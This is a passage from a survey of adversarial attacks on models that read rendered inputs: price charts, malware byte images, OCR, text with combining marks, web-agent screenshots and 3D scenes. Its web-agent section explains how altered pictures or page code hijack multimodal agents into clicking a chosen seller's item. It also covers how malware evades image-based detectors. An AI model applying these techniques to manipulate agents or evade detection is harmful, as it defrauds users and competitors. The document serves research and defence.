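Under the attack, more than 92% of forecasts across five stocks were "up" on average, while random changes of the same size moved that share by no more than two percentage points. A model that forecasts "up" for nearly every sample in a balanced set is right only about half the time, so the attack removed most of the networks' skill. The attack was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times.

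The attacker doesn't need to know the network. On IBM and Apple shares, patterns computed for one network made the others forecast "up" on 93% to 95% of samples. Nehemya and colleagues suspect that the three networks share a weakness because the same code prepares their inputs. A renderer also prepares inputs, so a flaw in a popular chart-drawing program might likewise expose many models.

For stocks costing $100 to $200, the average price change was 3.6 cents. Some of the altered prices might never appear in a genuine feed, because the published algorithm limits the overall size of the changes but doesn't require whole cents or check that each minute's high is still its highest price. A simple filter for impossible records might therefore stop some of the attack.

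Nehemya and colleagues also argue that the order-book attack works only for stocks with low trading volume, because in a busy market the book can change before the attacker has finished. Goldblum and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their simulation, where Nvidia had the lowest volume and was the hardest target. But the simulation leaves out the attacker's delay, so the result doesn't refute the objection.

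Defences did poorly even when Nehemya and colleagues gave the defender the exact pattern in advance. One detector missed the altered data and another raised many false alarms. Retraining a network on data of which 40% was altered lowered the share of "up" forecasts under attack from over 90% to around 70%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data from almost 70% to just under 60%. A simpler defence is to buy the same data from several brokers and compare them, although this costs more and brokers' records can differ even without an attack. Comparing feeds wouldn't stop an attacker who places real orders, because every broker would pass on the same altered order book.

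### Training on altered candlesticks

The Gramian-field candlestick network described earlier does take images. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains it on altered price series to try to make it more stable.

They altered the prices through the diagonal of each field, as in the earlier attack, but used random factors between 0.99 and 1.01 and returned to the original after at most three rounds. They kept an altered image only if the network still recognised the original pattern, then trained new networks on equal numbers of original and altered images.

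Average accuracy over 100 training runs rose from 90.72% to 90.85%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.013) but too small to matter much in practice. The researchers then attacked the most accurate network from each group, succeeding on 70.9% of examples for the ordinary network and 62.6% for the one trained on altered prices. The attack was less effective against the second network on seven of the eight patterns and slightly more effective on the other. Because the researchers attacked only one network from each group, some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

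Chen and colleagues recognise that small price changes can alter the correct label. If a candle's close moves from just below its open to just above it, the candle changes from black to white and the named pattern may disappear. To guard against this, they kept only the images that the network classified as before. But this uses the network to check its own training data, so an image that has lost its pattern but is still classified as before enters the training set with the wrong label. As in the earlier study, applying the pattern rules to the altered prices would have caught such cases.

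The size of the changes also doesn't measure what they would cost a trader. The diagonal entry for a rescaled price x is 2x² − 1, so reducing its magnitude by 1% moves the lowest price in the window by about 7% of the window's range and the highest by only 0.25%. A price about 71% of the way up the range doesn't move at all, because its entry is zero. The study doesn't show which of the altered series a trader could produce.

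### Recent attacks on trading systems

Researchers are still attacking forecasts through price series. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) tests slope-based attacks on N-HiTS, a neural network that forecasts time series. A four-layer convolutional network trained to separate altered from genuine data was right only 52.1% of the time for one attack and 56.3% for another. The paper concludes that the attacks are stealthy, but a better detector might catch them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, notes that one attack on convolutional forecasting networks assumes white-box access and might not work on other models.

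Trading systems built on language models also take in news and social media. An attacker can publish a false story without the capital needed to move a price. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how agents that trade for private investors became a retail product within a year. It also cites an earlier experiment on a simulated trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. Manipulated headlines lowered that system's annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points.

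In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only add plausible social-media posts, up to a fixed limit, and knows nothing about the system's internals. Some arrangements of the agents reduced the effect of these posts. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) compares an attacker who plants web content with one who has tampered with an agent's instructions inside the system, which requires much more access. The systems in both papers take text rather than rendered charts, so their losses don't indicate how a chart model would perform. But the papers show that access to source data can be easy to get.

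### Which bytes can change?

An attacker can set a grey level in a byte plot by writing the corresponding byte to the program file, but the program may then stop working. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, point out that an altered Windows file must also keep a valid format, which doesn't guarantee that the program will run. Changing one byte in a file's data section usually leaves the format valid but is likely to crash the program.

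Other bytes have no effect on the program, such as unused space between sections or data after the end of the program. If F is the set of pixels that show such free bytes, an attacker who changes only these can produce the images

$$\{\,x' : x'_i = x_i \ \text{for } i \notin F, \quad x'_i \in \{0, \tfrac{1}{255}, \dots, 1\} \ \text{for } i \in F\,\}$$

A pixel ball allows small changes to every pixel, while this set allows any change to a few pixels. Suppose an image has 50,176 pixels, of which 1,000 show free bytes with value 0 (black), and every pixel gradient has the same size m with a random sign. An attack that can change every pixel by up to one grey level can raise the loss by up to 50,176m/255, or about 197m. Changing the free bytes from black to white wherever this helps raises the loss by about 500m. An attacker who could change only the free bytes, and only by one grey level, would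 raise it by only about 2m.

These figures assume that the loss remains linear, which is doubtful when a pixel changes from black to white. But they show that a ball can allow changes to too many pixels while limiting the size of each change far too tightly. A certificate for a one-level ball would cover almost none of the changes this attacker can make.

Adding bytes has an even larger effect on the picture. In an image 224 pixels wide, 224 extra bytes near the start of the file push everything after them down by one row. Most of the later pixels may then change greatly, even though the original instructions are intact. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that malware does not need to resemble its original. A limit on visible change therefore has little basis here.

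Early attacks violated these constraints. Ling and colleagues describe a 2019 method, ATMPA, that applied standard pixel attacks to malware images and destroyed the files' structure, so they could no longer run. *COPYCAT* (2019) criticises earlier work for treating the whole file as open to change and corrupting its code. Its own attack puts the adversarial noise after the original program. A detector that uses only the first 50,176 bytes would miss that noise if the original program is at least that long, and a defender can strip such padding before drawing the image. *Case Study* (2024) still illustrated the threat to malware detectors with faint noise added to a malware image.

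### Evading detectors with altered files

In *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) tried to make changes that were harder for a defender to strip out. Their attack inserts instructions that do nothing into the program's code, using white-box access to the detector to choose them. The detector, a small convolutional network, recognised 99% of malware and 100% of harmless programs before the attack.

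The attack evaded the detector with 172 of 174 files from one malware family. It took 78 seconds per file on average and added code equal to 36% of the original file's size. In a family of much larger programs, it succeeded on 9 of 11 files but took about six hours for each. It worked poorly on programs with very little code. The paper's headline success rate of 98% therefore comes mainly from files whose size suits the attack, although the researchers report similar results for other families with similar amounts of code.

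The detector may also have been easy to fool. The researchers had only about 150 harmless programs and trained on equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, so the network learned from a few hundred examples at most. The harmless and malicious files also came from different collections, which can let a network learn differences between the collections instead of signs of malicious code.

Benkraouda and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector classified the altered image as harmless. They argue that the malware still works "by construction", because they changed no original instructions and the added ones do nothing. That is a reason to expect the files to work, but confirming it requires running them, because moving code can break references from one part of a program to another.

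In *Q-MALDetect*, El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026) tested pixel attacks and rebuilt files on the same detector. The detector, a convolutional network followed by a small simulated quantum circuit, classifies Linux programs from their first 50,176 bytes. They trained it on 1,200 programs and attacked 100 malicious files held out of training. Its 97.2% accuracy was measured on the training files, so it doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag new harmless programs.

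With changes to each pixel limited to 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, FGSM made the detector miss 42.3% of the malicious files it had previously recognised, and PGD made it miss 52.3%. Running PGD on FGSM's output raised this to 78.7%, but the two attacks together could change a pixel by up to twice the limit. None of the altered images was meant to correspond to a working program.

To attack through the files, the researchers inserted instructions that do nothing, repaired the references this disturbed, and drew new images from the modified files. The better of two versions evaded the detector with 32.9% of the rebuilt files. This percentage excludes malware they couldn't rebuild, so the success rate over all recognised malware is at most 32.9%.

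El Maouaki and colleagues warn against comparing the two success rates directly, because they measure different weaknesses. The pixel attack could change every byte slightly, while the file attack could only add code in one place. The file attack's lower success rate may reflect this restriction rather than the limits of what a malware author could do. Benkraouda and colleagues' results suggest that more freedom can help an attacker a great deal, though they used a different detector and different files.

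El Maouaki and colleagues filtered the detector's input with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, which tends to remove faint noise. With the filter, PGD's success rate fell from 52.3% to 27.3%, but the success rate of rebuilt files rose from 32.9% to 39.7%. The researchers found that the filtered model gave more weight to the code section, where their file attack makes its changes, but they don't claim to have proved that this caused the rise. The rise is also at most seven files in a test of 100, so it is much weaker evidence than the drop under PGD. Retraining on both kinds of attack lowered both rates.

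The researchers checked that every rebuilt malware file had a valid structure, but they tested whether altered programs still ran only on harmless ones. So neither study shows that the malware that evaded its image-based detector could still do harm. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware visualisation, finds that most attacks in the field use changes that do not reliably keep files working, and that few tools exist to check whether the altered files still work.

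Ling and colleagues recommend comparing how the original and altered files behave in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that analyse a program's behaviour rather than its image, ran each version five times. Repeated runs help separate the effect of an alteration from ordinary variation. But some programs show only part of their behaviour in a sandbox, so the two records can match even when the alteration has broken a harmful function.

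## When does an attacker control pixels, and when only the text or page behind them?

A company can use DeepSeek-OCR, which recovers text from images, to transcribe invoices that customers upload as scans. The customer then chooses every pixel. If the company uses the same model to read its own long text files, drawn as images to save tokens, an outsider who wants to mislead the model can usually choose only the characters. A pixel attack therefore matches the attacker's access only in the first case.

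### Uploaded pictures

Customers upload scans of receipts, photographs of identity cards and screenshots of payments, and sellers upload pictures of their goods. Both can edit the image file directly.

An attacker who controls the pixels often doesn't need an invisible change. If only software checks a receipt, the attacker can draw one with a different total. A pixel budget is a realistic limit when a person also looks at the image and the attacker wants the person and the software to read it differently. For example, a clerk might see 100 euros on an invoice while the software records 1,000.

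Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tested DeepSeek-OCR with the access a customer of an online service would have. Their attacker submits an image and gets back the transcription, but no weights, gradients or probabilities. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels and gets at most 181 transcriptions per page. The test software saves every image as a JPEG before the model processes it, which can push some pixels past the 8-level limit, so the limit holds only for the image before compression.

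To measure the damage, Sun and colleagues compare the new transcription a with the original one b:

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

Here M is the total length of the passages that match, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. An attack meant only to spoil the transcription succeeds if the score falls to 0.05 or below.

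Only pilot results are available so far. The attack did not reach that threshold on any of the nine English pages completed. In a second test, on Chinese pages, the attacker tried to change the transcription to a chosen text, but the transcription did not change in any completed run.

The attack did more damage on a demonstration page outside the formal test. The model kept repeating the same passage, so the transcription grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters and the score fell to 0.057. The extra length explains part of that fall, since a text that long would score only 0.44 even if it contained the whole original. But at 0.057, only about 1,000 of the original characters still matched. On another demonstration page, the attacker tried to make the model output a particular phrase, but the transcription instead shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151.

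The zero out of nine is weak evidence of robustness. To meet the threshold, an attack must destroy nearly the whole transcription, but one wrong digit in a total on a 2,000-character page leaves the score at 0.9995. A search limited to 181 transcriptions may also miss changes that a longer search would find. Since DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, an attacker who knows that a service uses it can compute gradients on their own hardware. Sun and colleagues did not test such an attack.

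The demonstration pages are also weak evidence of fragility. Sun and colleagues have not yet run the planned comparisons with random noise, blur and plain JPEG compression, or measured how much the transcription varies when they submit the same clean page repeatedly. They make no general claim about the attack's success until they finish the full evaluation.

### Choosing characters instead of pixels

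Some services defend against hidden changes to text by rendering it as an image for the model. A message can contain invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look the same as Latin ones. A person sees no difference, but these characters change the input of a language model that reads the text directly. Rendering the message removes the hidden differences.

*When Vision Fails* (2023) describes an attack on this defence by someone who can choose only characters. Unicode includes *combining marks*, which add an accent, dot or stroke to the letter before them. The attacker adds up to five of these marks to a text, and the renderer draws them as small dark shapes in the image. To choose the marks, the attacker needs a few hundred of the model's outputs per text, but not its weights.

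The table gives average results for 500 texts per system. TrOCR is Microsoft's text recognition model. The chrF score measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. Both run from 0 to 100.

| System | Measure | No marks | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | character edits between input and output | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then Facebook's English–French translator | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
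| TrOCR, then IBM's classifier of toxic comments | accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translator that takes rendered text | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering with Google's CANINE | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

CANINE takes character codes as input, not images, so its result doesn't concern rendering. The toxicity classifier was right less than half the time with only two marks.

The marks are visible, so the attacker depends on people reading past them. The researchers asked 200 people recruited online whether each of 12 marked sentences was toxic. At least 93.8% of the answers were correct for each of the six sentences the model got wrong, and the lowest figure across all 12 was 80.4%. The researchers chose short sentences by hand, so the survey doesn't show how well people understand a long marked text.

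In pixel terms, this attacker resembles the malware author who can overwrite only a file's unused bytes. A mark changes few pixels, but it can turn them from white to black, a change of 255 grey levels. The marked image then lies far outside any ball with a radius of a few levels, so by the rule of inclusion a certificate for such a ball doesn't cover it.

The limited choice of characters also helps the tester. The attack used 73 marks that the chosen font supports, so a 50-character sentence has 50 × 73 = 3,650 ways to add one mark and about 6.7 million ways to add two. A tester can run the model on all 3,650 images and find the exact worst case for one mark, which amounts to a certificate for that sentence, font and renderer. Testing every way to add two marks would take longer but is still feasible for a small model. Five marks give about 5 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, too many to test, so the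 tester has to search for damaging ones, as with pixels.

A service that renders the text itself can also remove combining marks before rendering it. Removing all of them would damage text in languages that need them, so a better filter would keep the combinations that occur in the text's language. The service can't filter text this way when it arrives on paper. *When Vision Fails* gives the example of a legal team that adds combining marks to the documents it must disclose and prints them, so that the opposing side can read the pages but can't search them. The opposing side's software receives a scan, which has no character codes to filter until a model transcribes it.

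### Typing errors and look-alike letters

Other studies find that rendering text as images makes language models more robust. Hu and colleagues report that MIXAR, their multilingual model for rendered text, withstands changes to the written form of words better than models with a token vocabulary. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave images of text to existing models that accept both text and pictures, such as Qwen2.5-VL. Changing the characters, the words or their appearance reduced performance much less than when the same kind of model received ordinary tokens.

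The likely reason is that a misspelled word no longer matches its usual token, so the model gets several unrelated fragments. In an image, the same error changes only one or two letter shapes.

In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), Tang, Xia and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT, a vocabulary-based model trained on broadly similar English text. They trained both models on clean examples and tested them on text with typing errors. As the errors increased, PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT, and it could overtake BERT when the text was very noisy. But PIXEL was less accurate on clean text. In one comparison on clean film reviews, BERT classified 92.3% correctly and PIXEL 85.9%.

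PIXEL was also harder to train for a task. Nine of ten training runs succeeded at one learning rate and none at a slightly higher one, while BERT succeeded every time at both. The robustness result applies only to models that trained successfully.

The share of accuracy a model keeps under noise can be misleading when comparing models. In a task with two equally common answers, a model that falls from 60% to 50% keeps 83% of its accuracy but does no better than guessing. A model that falls from 95% to 70% is still much more useful, even though it keeps only 74%. Studies that compare models this way should report accuracy at each noise level as well as the share kept.

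None of this is evidence about optimised pixel noise. Typing errors don't depend on the model, whereas a pixel attacker picks the change that does the most harm, which in the earlier linear example had 256 times the effect of a random one. Typing errors also pass through the renderer, so the model still gets ordinary letter shapes on a clean background, while pixel noise adds faint grey texture where rendered text never has any.

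Searching for the most damaging changes can make a large difference even when the attacker can only alter characters. Five combining marks chosen this way more than halved the score of the German–English translator, which works from pictures of text, as PIXEL and MIXAR do. The translator is a different model, so this doesn't contradict the results on typing errors, but it does show that tolerance of accidental changes doesn't guarantee tolerance of deliberate ones.

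The usual small-budget pixel test may not correspond to a possible input for MIXAR, whose experiments use images with only black and white pixels. If the software enforces this, an attacker can't change a pixel by a few grey levels without access to the program's internal values.

### Who can change what on a web page

A web agent is a program that operates a browser to carry out tasks such as shopping. At each step, it takes a screenshot and often lists the clickable elements, each with a label. A model receives these and returns text that recommends an action. Ordinary code then extracts a command from that text, such as "click 21", and has the browser click the element with label 21.

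Nobody outside the agent's computer can edit this screenshot directly, but the owner of the page can change its code, and a merchant or advertiser can often supply a picture that appears on the page. Three recent attacks assume different amounts of this access.

*WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest assumptions about the attacker. The first version of the paper, *EnvInjection* (2025), describes an attacker who runs the site or has broken into it and can rewrite the whole page's source code. The new code redraws the page with slightly altered pixels and keeps the original buttons working. The attacker knows the model's weights, the requests users are likely to make and the types of monitor they use, but not what the agent has done so far.

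Each type of monitor has a colour profile that converts the page's pixel values before they appear in a screenshot. An attacker who wants a particular screenshot must therefore find page pixels that produce it after conversion, which is another version of the inverse feature-mapping problem. Monitors also differ in size, so the attack changes only the area that all the targeted monitors can show.

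Wang and colleagues tested their WebInject attack on five open models, using 212 real and 500 synthetic pages and a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. The models returned exactly the attacker's chosen action, usually a click at a random point, in 96.3% to 97.5% of cases. When the researchers computed the changes for the screenshot and put them into the page without allowing for the colour conversion between the two, the success rate was 0.0% for every model. Targeting more types of monitor at once lowered WebInject's success rate slightly.

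An attacker who owns the page may not need to alter pixels, because the page's code already determines what a click does. A fraudulent page can open an advertisement wherever it is clicked. Altered pixels are more useful for influencing actions the page can't perform itself, such as typing private information or pressing a keyboard shortcut. Wang and colleagues also note that an attacker may be unable to change the code of highly trusted sites such as Amazon.

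In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the site is honest and the attacker is a merchant or advertiser who controls one region of about 300 × 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1,280 × 720 screen. The attacker again has the model's weights. The tests used 163 tasks with stored screenshots from 137 websites.

Dai and colleagues still gave the attacker information that a real advertiser would seldom have in advance. They prepared each picture for a particular screenshot and chose the target action knowing the user's request.

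Thirty people also compared pairs of screenshots and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE over a rival attack in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the paper's table, or 8 according to its text. This shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than the other attacks, but not whether someone who saw only the MIRAGE page would notice anything.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the least control over the page. In its attack, WebMirage, the attacker supplies a single picture, such as a product photograph or a profile portrait, and can't change it once the agent is running. The attacker has studied the agent's code and the model's weights beforehand and knows the site's general layout, but not the user's exact request, the neighbouring items or the picture's position on the page.

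| Attack | Control over the page | Knowledge besides the model's weights | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject | source code of the whole page | likely requests, types of monitor | the model returns the exact target action | 96–98% |
| MIRAGE | one region | the rest of the page | the agent predicts the target action and the right element | 70–97% with the agent SeeAct |
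| WebMirage | one picture | the agent's code, the site's general layout | the browser clicks the attacker's item | 85–96% |

Since the last two columns change together, the rates don't show which attack is strongest. A click in the browser requires every earlier stage to work as the attacker intended, so WebMirage had to meet the hardest criterion.

### From the model's answer to the browser's click

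Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks from 13 public websites and a simulated shop. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. They compared WebMirage with three earlier attacks: EIA, which plants written instructions in the page's text; VWA-Adv, which alters a picture to change how the model describes it; and Chameleon, which alters a picture to make the model return a fixed command. The table shows how often the browser clicked the attacker's item.

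| Agent | EIA | VWA-Adv | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena agent with the page's structure as text | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena agent with labels on the screenshot | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |

Averaged over the four agents, WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time and Chameleon, the strongest of the earlier attacks, 17.4%.

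The earlier attacks fail partly because labels change. Suppose a seller's lamp has label 3 on the page for which the attacker prepared the picture. The next time the page loads, the lamp has label 5 and a competitor's lamp has label 3. If the attack still makes the model return "click 3", the browser opens the competitor's lamp. WebMirage allows for this by preparing the picture for many arrangements of the page, each with its own labels.

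Another reason is that the agent sends only the action and the label to the browser and discards the rest of the model's text, so an attack that changes the explanation may leave the command unchanged. When Han and colleagues aimed WebMirage at the model's full answer instead of the command alone, average success fell from 91.9% to 70.4%. The computation for the full answer also did not converge within the allowed number of steps, which may explain some of the drop.

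Dai and colleagues' results show a similar loss in a different setting. The agent SeeAct first describes its next action in words and then selects a matching element on the page. With the model Phi-4, their reproduction of WebInject changed the description as intended in 81.6% of tasks, but the agent went on to select the intended element in only 17.2% of tasks. For MIRAGE, the two figures were 98.3% and 97.2% with Phi-4, and 95.0% and 70.2% with Llama 3.2.

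The gap between 91.9% and 17.4% probably overstates how weak the earlier attacks are at the tasks they were designed for. Han and colleagues had to adapt all three, because EIA targets form filling, VWA-Adv targets the model's description, and Chameleon targets opening a web address. These figures also come from page arrangements that WebMirage had used in preparation. The gap remained large with SeeAct on new arrangements, where WebMirage succeeded in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. Chameleon reached at most 12.5% and VWA-Adv at most 5.5%.

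WebMirage was least successful on sites for home services such as babysitting. Han and colleagues point out that these sites have smaller pictures and that users often ask for qualities a picture doesn't show, such as experience.

Once SeeAct had clicked the attacker's item, it completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of tasks. The seller's control over the agents is limited, however. When the item was visible but irrelevant to the request, they chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. The main harm demonstrated is that a dishonest seller takes business from competitors whose goods suit the user better.

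### How much depends on knowing the model

All three attacks require the weights of the agent's model or of a closely related one. A WebMirage picture prepared for one model still worked 81% to 94% of the time on later versions and other closely related models. On models from different families, success fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%. The picture still made the attacker's command more probable in every case, but usually not enough to change the click.

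The models in these studies are open and fairly small, and several date from 2023 or 2024. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tested closed models, so high success rates on open models don't show how often the attacks would work on current commercial agents. But a company that builds its agent on an open model can't rely on secrecy, because a fine-tuned version may stay similar enough to the original for the same image to work on both.

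Websites usually process uploaded pictures, which could weaken the attack. Han and colleagues inserted their pictures locally in the browser instead of uploading them to a real site, which might have compressed or cropped them. When they applied JPEG compression themselves, at quality 75 out of 100, the attack's average success fell from 91.9% to 75.2%, and the agents' accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 89.3%. A slight blur lowered the attack's success to 82.5% without reducing accuracy.

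In a test on shopping sites, replacing the simple labels with random six-character codes reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 15.9%. The lower attack rate has little value because an agent that inaccurate is of little use even without an attacker. Training models to handle such codes might restore their accuracy, but nobody yet knows whether the protection would last.

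Defences designed for other attacks barely helped. A detector of planted instructions only lowered WebMirage's success to 86.5%, because the picture contains no instructions to detect. A filter that blocks risky actions had no effect, because buying a different lamp from the same shop does not look risky.

Tests with written instructions can't replace tests with altered pictures. A developer who had tested Han and colleagues' four agents only with EIA's planted text would have found success rates of 5% to 10% and might have called the agents fairly safe. Planted text can work much better on other agents. In Dai and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw, an agent framework running on Qwen2.5-VL, one simple form succeeded in 44.2% of tasks, compared with 98.5% for MIRAGE. An attacker also doesn't need to know a model's weights to plant text, so this may be the more practical attack on an agent built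 on a closed model.

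## Do results on pixels predict results on source data?

Pixel attacks are popular partly because they are easy to set up and quick to run. Standard software includes PGD, whereas an attack on source data needs someone who knows how to change a program or a price series without breaking it. PGD can also be much faster. In a malware test in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that rewrites the program took 45 seconds.

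Researchers would therefore like to use easier pixel attacks in place of realistic attacks on source data, either to predict robustness or to train for it. Prediction works if models that resist pixel attacks also resist source-data attacks, while training works if attacked pixels can be used to make a model resist source-data attacks. Pixel attacks may be useful for one purpose but not the other. For example, the two weaknesses may usually occur in the same models, yet training on attacked pixels may remove only one of them.

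### The same objects attacked in two ways

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, attacked the same pictures through their pixels and through their source data. The pictures show 3D objects from 55 categories, each rendered from its surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each point), its illumination and its material, which determines how it reflects light. The attacks targeted two networks trained to classify the objects, AlexNet and ResNet-34. The test used 233 pictures that both networks classified correctly, chosen from those that ResNet-34 classified with the highest confidence.

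Both attacks used a multi-step version of FGSM. The scene attack passed the gradient back through the renderer to the scene parameters. Neither attack could change a pixel by more than 18 grey levels. The table gives the success rate and the visible change, measured as the root-mean-square change in a pixel's colour, in thousandths of the full brightness range.

| What the attack changes | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: visible change | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: visible change |
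|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| All three scene properties | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

On ResNet-34, changing all the scene properties together worked almost as often as changing pixels, but with about three times the visible change. Most of that success probably comes from the surface normals. The scene description has one normal for each pixel, so the attack can adjust the picture almost pixel by pixel. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, object that changing normals this way may produce implausible shapes. The normals of a real surface have to fit together, and changing each one separately can break that rule, so some of these pictures may not be reachable images. Illumination and material are closer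 to what someone could change in a real scene.

The pixel test did not predict which network would better resist changes of illumination and material. It fooled AlexNet on all 233 pictures and ResNet-34 on 232, so the two look equally fragile. But changes of illumination fooled AlexNet on 69 pictures and ResNet-34 on 33, and changes of material fooled them on 44 and 8. The pixel attack even needed a slightly smaller visible change to fool ResNet-34. Two networks are too few to measure a correlation, but they show that a pixel test can't rank models when it fools all of them on nearly every picture.

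The rates for illumination also understate the effect lighting can have. The search allowed only changes that kept every pixel within 18 grey levels of its old value, but moving a lamp can change pixels by more than that. The 14.16% is the share of pictures on which the search found a lighting change within this limit that fooled the network.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a system that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes. Pixel attacks succeeded in 96.33% of cases, attacks that changed illumination in 48.67%, attacks that changed material in 8.33%, and attacks that changed all scene properties together in 90.67%. Across the three models, pixel attacks succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases and illumination attacks in 14% to 49%.

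### Was the search strong enough?

Zeng and colleagues also searched for scene parameters that would reproduce completed pixel attacks on AlexNet. They tried two optimisation methods at three step sizes, but the rendered picture got hardly any closer to the attacked one. AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 cases and returned to the correct one in most of the others. They conclude that either suitable scene parameters don't exist or current search methods can't find them.

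Failing to copy one harmful image doesn't rule out others, and the direct search for harmful normals succeeded on nearly nine pictures in ten. The same limit applies to averaging a finished pixel attack over the blocks of an indicator image.

The direct search can also be too weak. In another test, Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a 3D program that provides no gradients. Their attack estimated the effect of each of 14 parameters for lighting, colour, position and rotation by changing it slightly in both directions and re-rendering the image. Out of 102 images, the pixel attack fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102, while the scene attack fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6.

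Against the question-answering system, the pixel attack succeeded more often when the search ran longer. With Blender pictures, it succeeded on 66 of 100 targets within 500 steps and on 93 within 1,200. Zeng and colleagues stopped the scene attack at 500 steps to save computing time, after it had succeeded on 22 targets. That figure is therefore a lower limit, and they acknowledge that a better search might find more.

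Gradients can mislead a search even when a renderer provides them. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, explain that a standard renderer colours each pixel from a single triangle of the object's surface. If the triangle is all one colour, moving its corner slightly leaves the pixel unchanged, so the derivative is zero. A larger move may put another triangle in front and change the pixel completely. The closing tick on a hard-edged price chart behaves the same way. Some renderers avoid this by estimating the gradient from neighbouring pixels, and others blur the edges so that each triangle affects several pixels.

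Xiao and colleagues used such a renderer in MeshAdv, an attack that moves the corner points of an object's surface or recolours its faces. They rendered objects from seven classes under fixed camera and lighting settings and tried to make two networks mistake each object for each of the other six classes. The attack succeeded in 98.6% to 100% of cases. In a survey, people picked the right label from two choices in 99.3% of trials.

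Source-data attacks are therefore not inherently weak. MeshAdv can adjust many parameters that each affect a small part of the image, so it has nearly as much freedom as a pixel attack and much more than an attacker who controls a few lamps. The comparison with the earlier experiment is rough because the networks, objects and limits on change all differ.

MeshAdv's success also depends on the renderer. When Xiao and colleagues drew the altered objects in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer, with the same camera and lighting, the two networks misclassified about 60% of them but rarely chose the attack's target class. New camera angles weakened the attack too. Objects prepared for 15 views within a 15-degree range made the network predict the target class from 79% of new angles in that range, compared with 28% for objects prepared for five views across 60 degrees.

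### Later models and printed pictures

More recent attacks let the scene change by larger amounts. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) search over only six numbers: three rotation angles, two shifts and the object's size. The resulting pictures reduced the recognition performance of the vision-language models OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 by 65% to 80%. GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, lost nearly half its performance on open-ended tasks such as describing pictures. An attack with few parameters can therefore reduce performance greatly if each parameter can change a lot. Some of the reduction could come from faults in the pictures, because the method uses generative models to redraw the object. Ruan and colleagues try to prevent this by penalising pictures that look unnatural.

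In *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model, scored 78.6 on questions about ordinary photographs and 63.7 under harmful lighting found by a search. Random lighting lowered the score to 69.0, which is almost two thirds of that drop. For the other models, random lighting accounted for between a quarter and just over half of the drop. In the earlier linear example, random pixel noise had a far smaller share of the effect of a gradient-based attack. Sensitivity to lighting therefore looks more like an ordinary weakness, which tests without an attacker could also reveal.

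More recently, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) studied lighting that an attacker could set up in a room, and *ComplicitSplat* (2025) studied renderers that rebuild a scene from photographs. Testing whether pixel scores predict weaknesses in these settings would require a paired experiment like Zeng and colleagues', using several current models and the same pictures.

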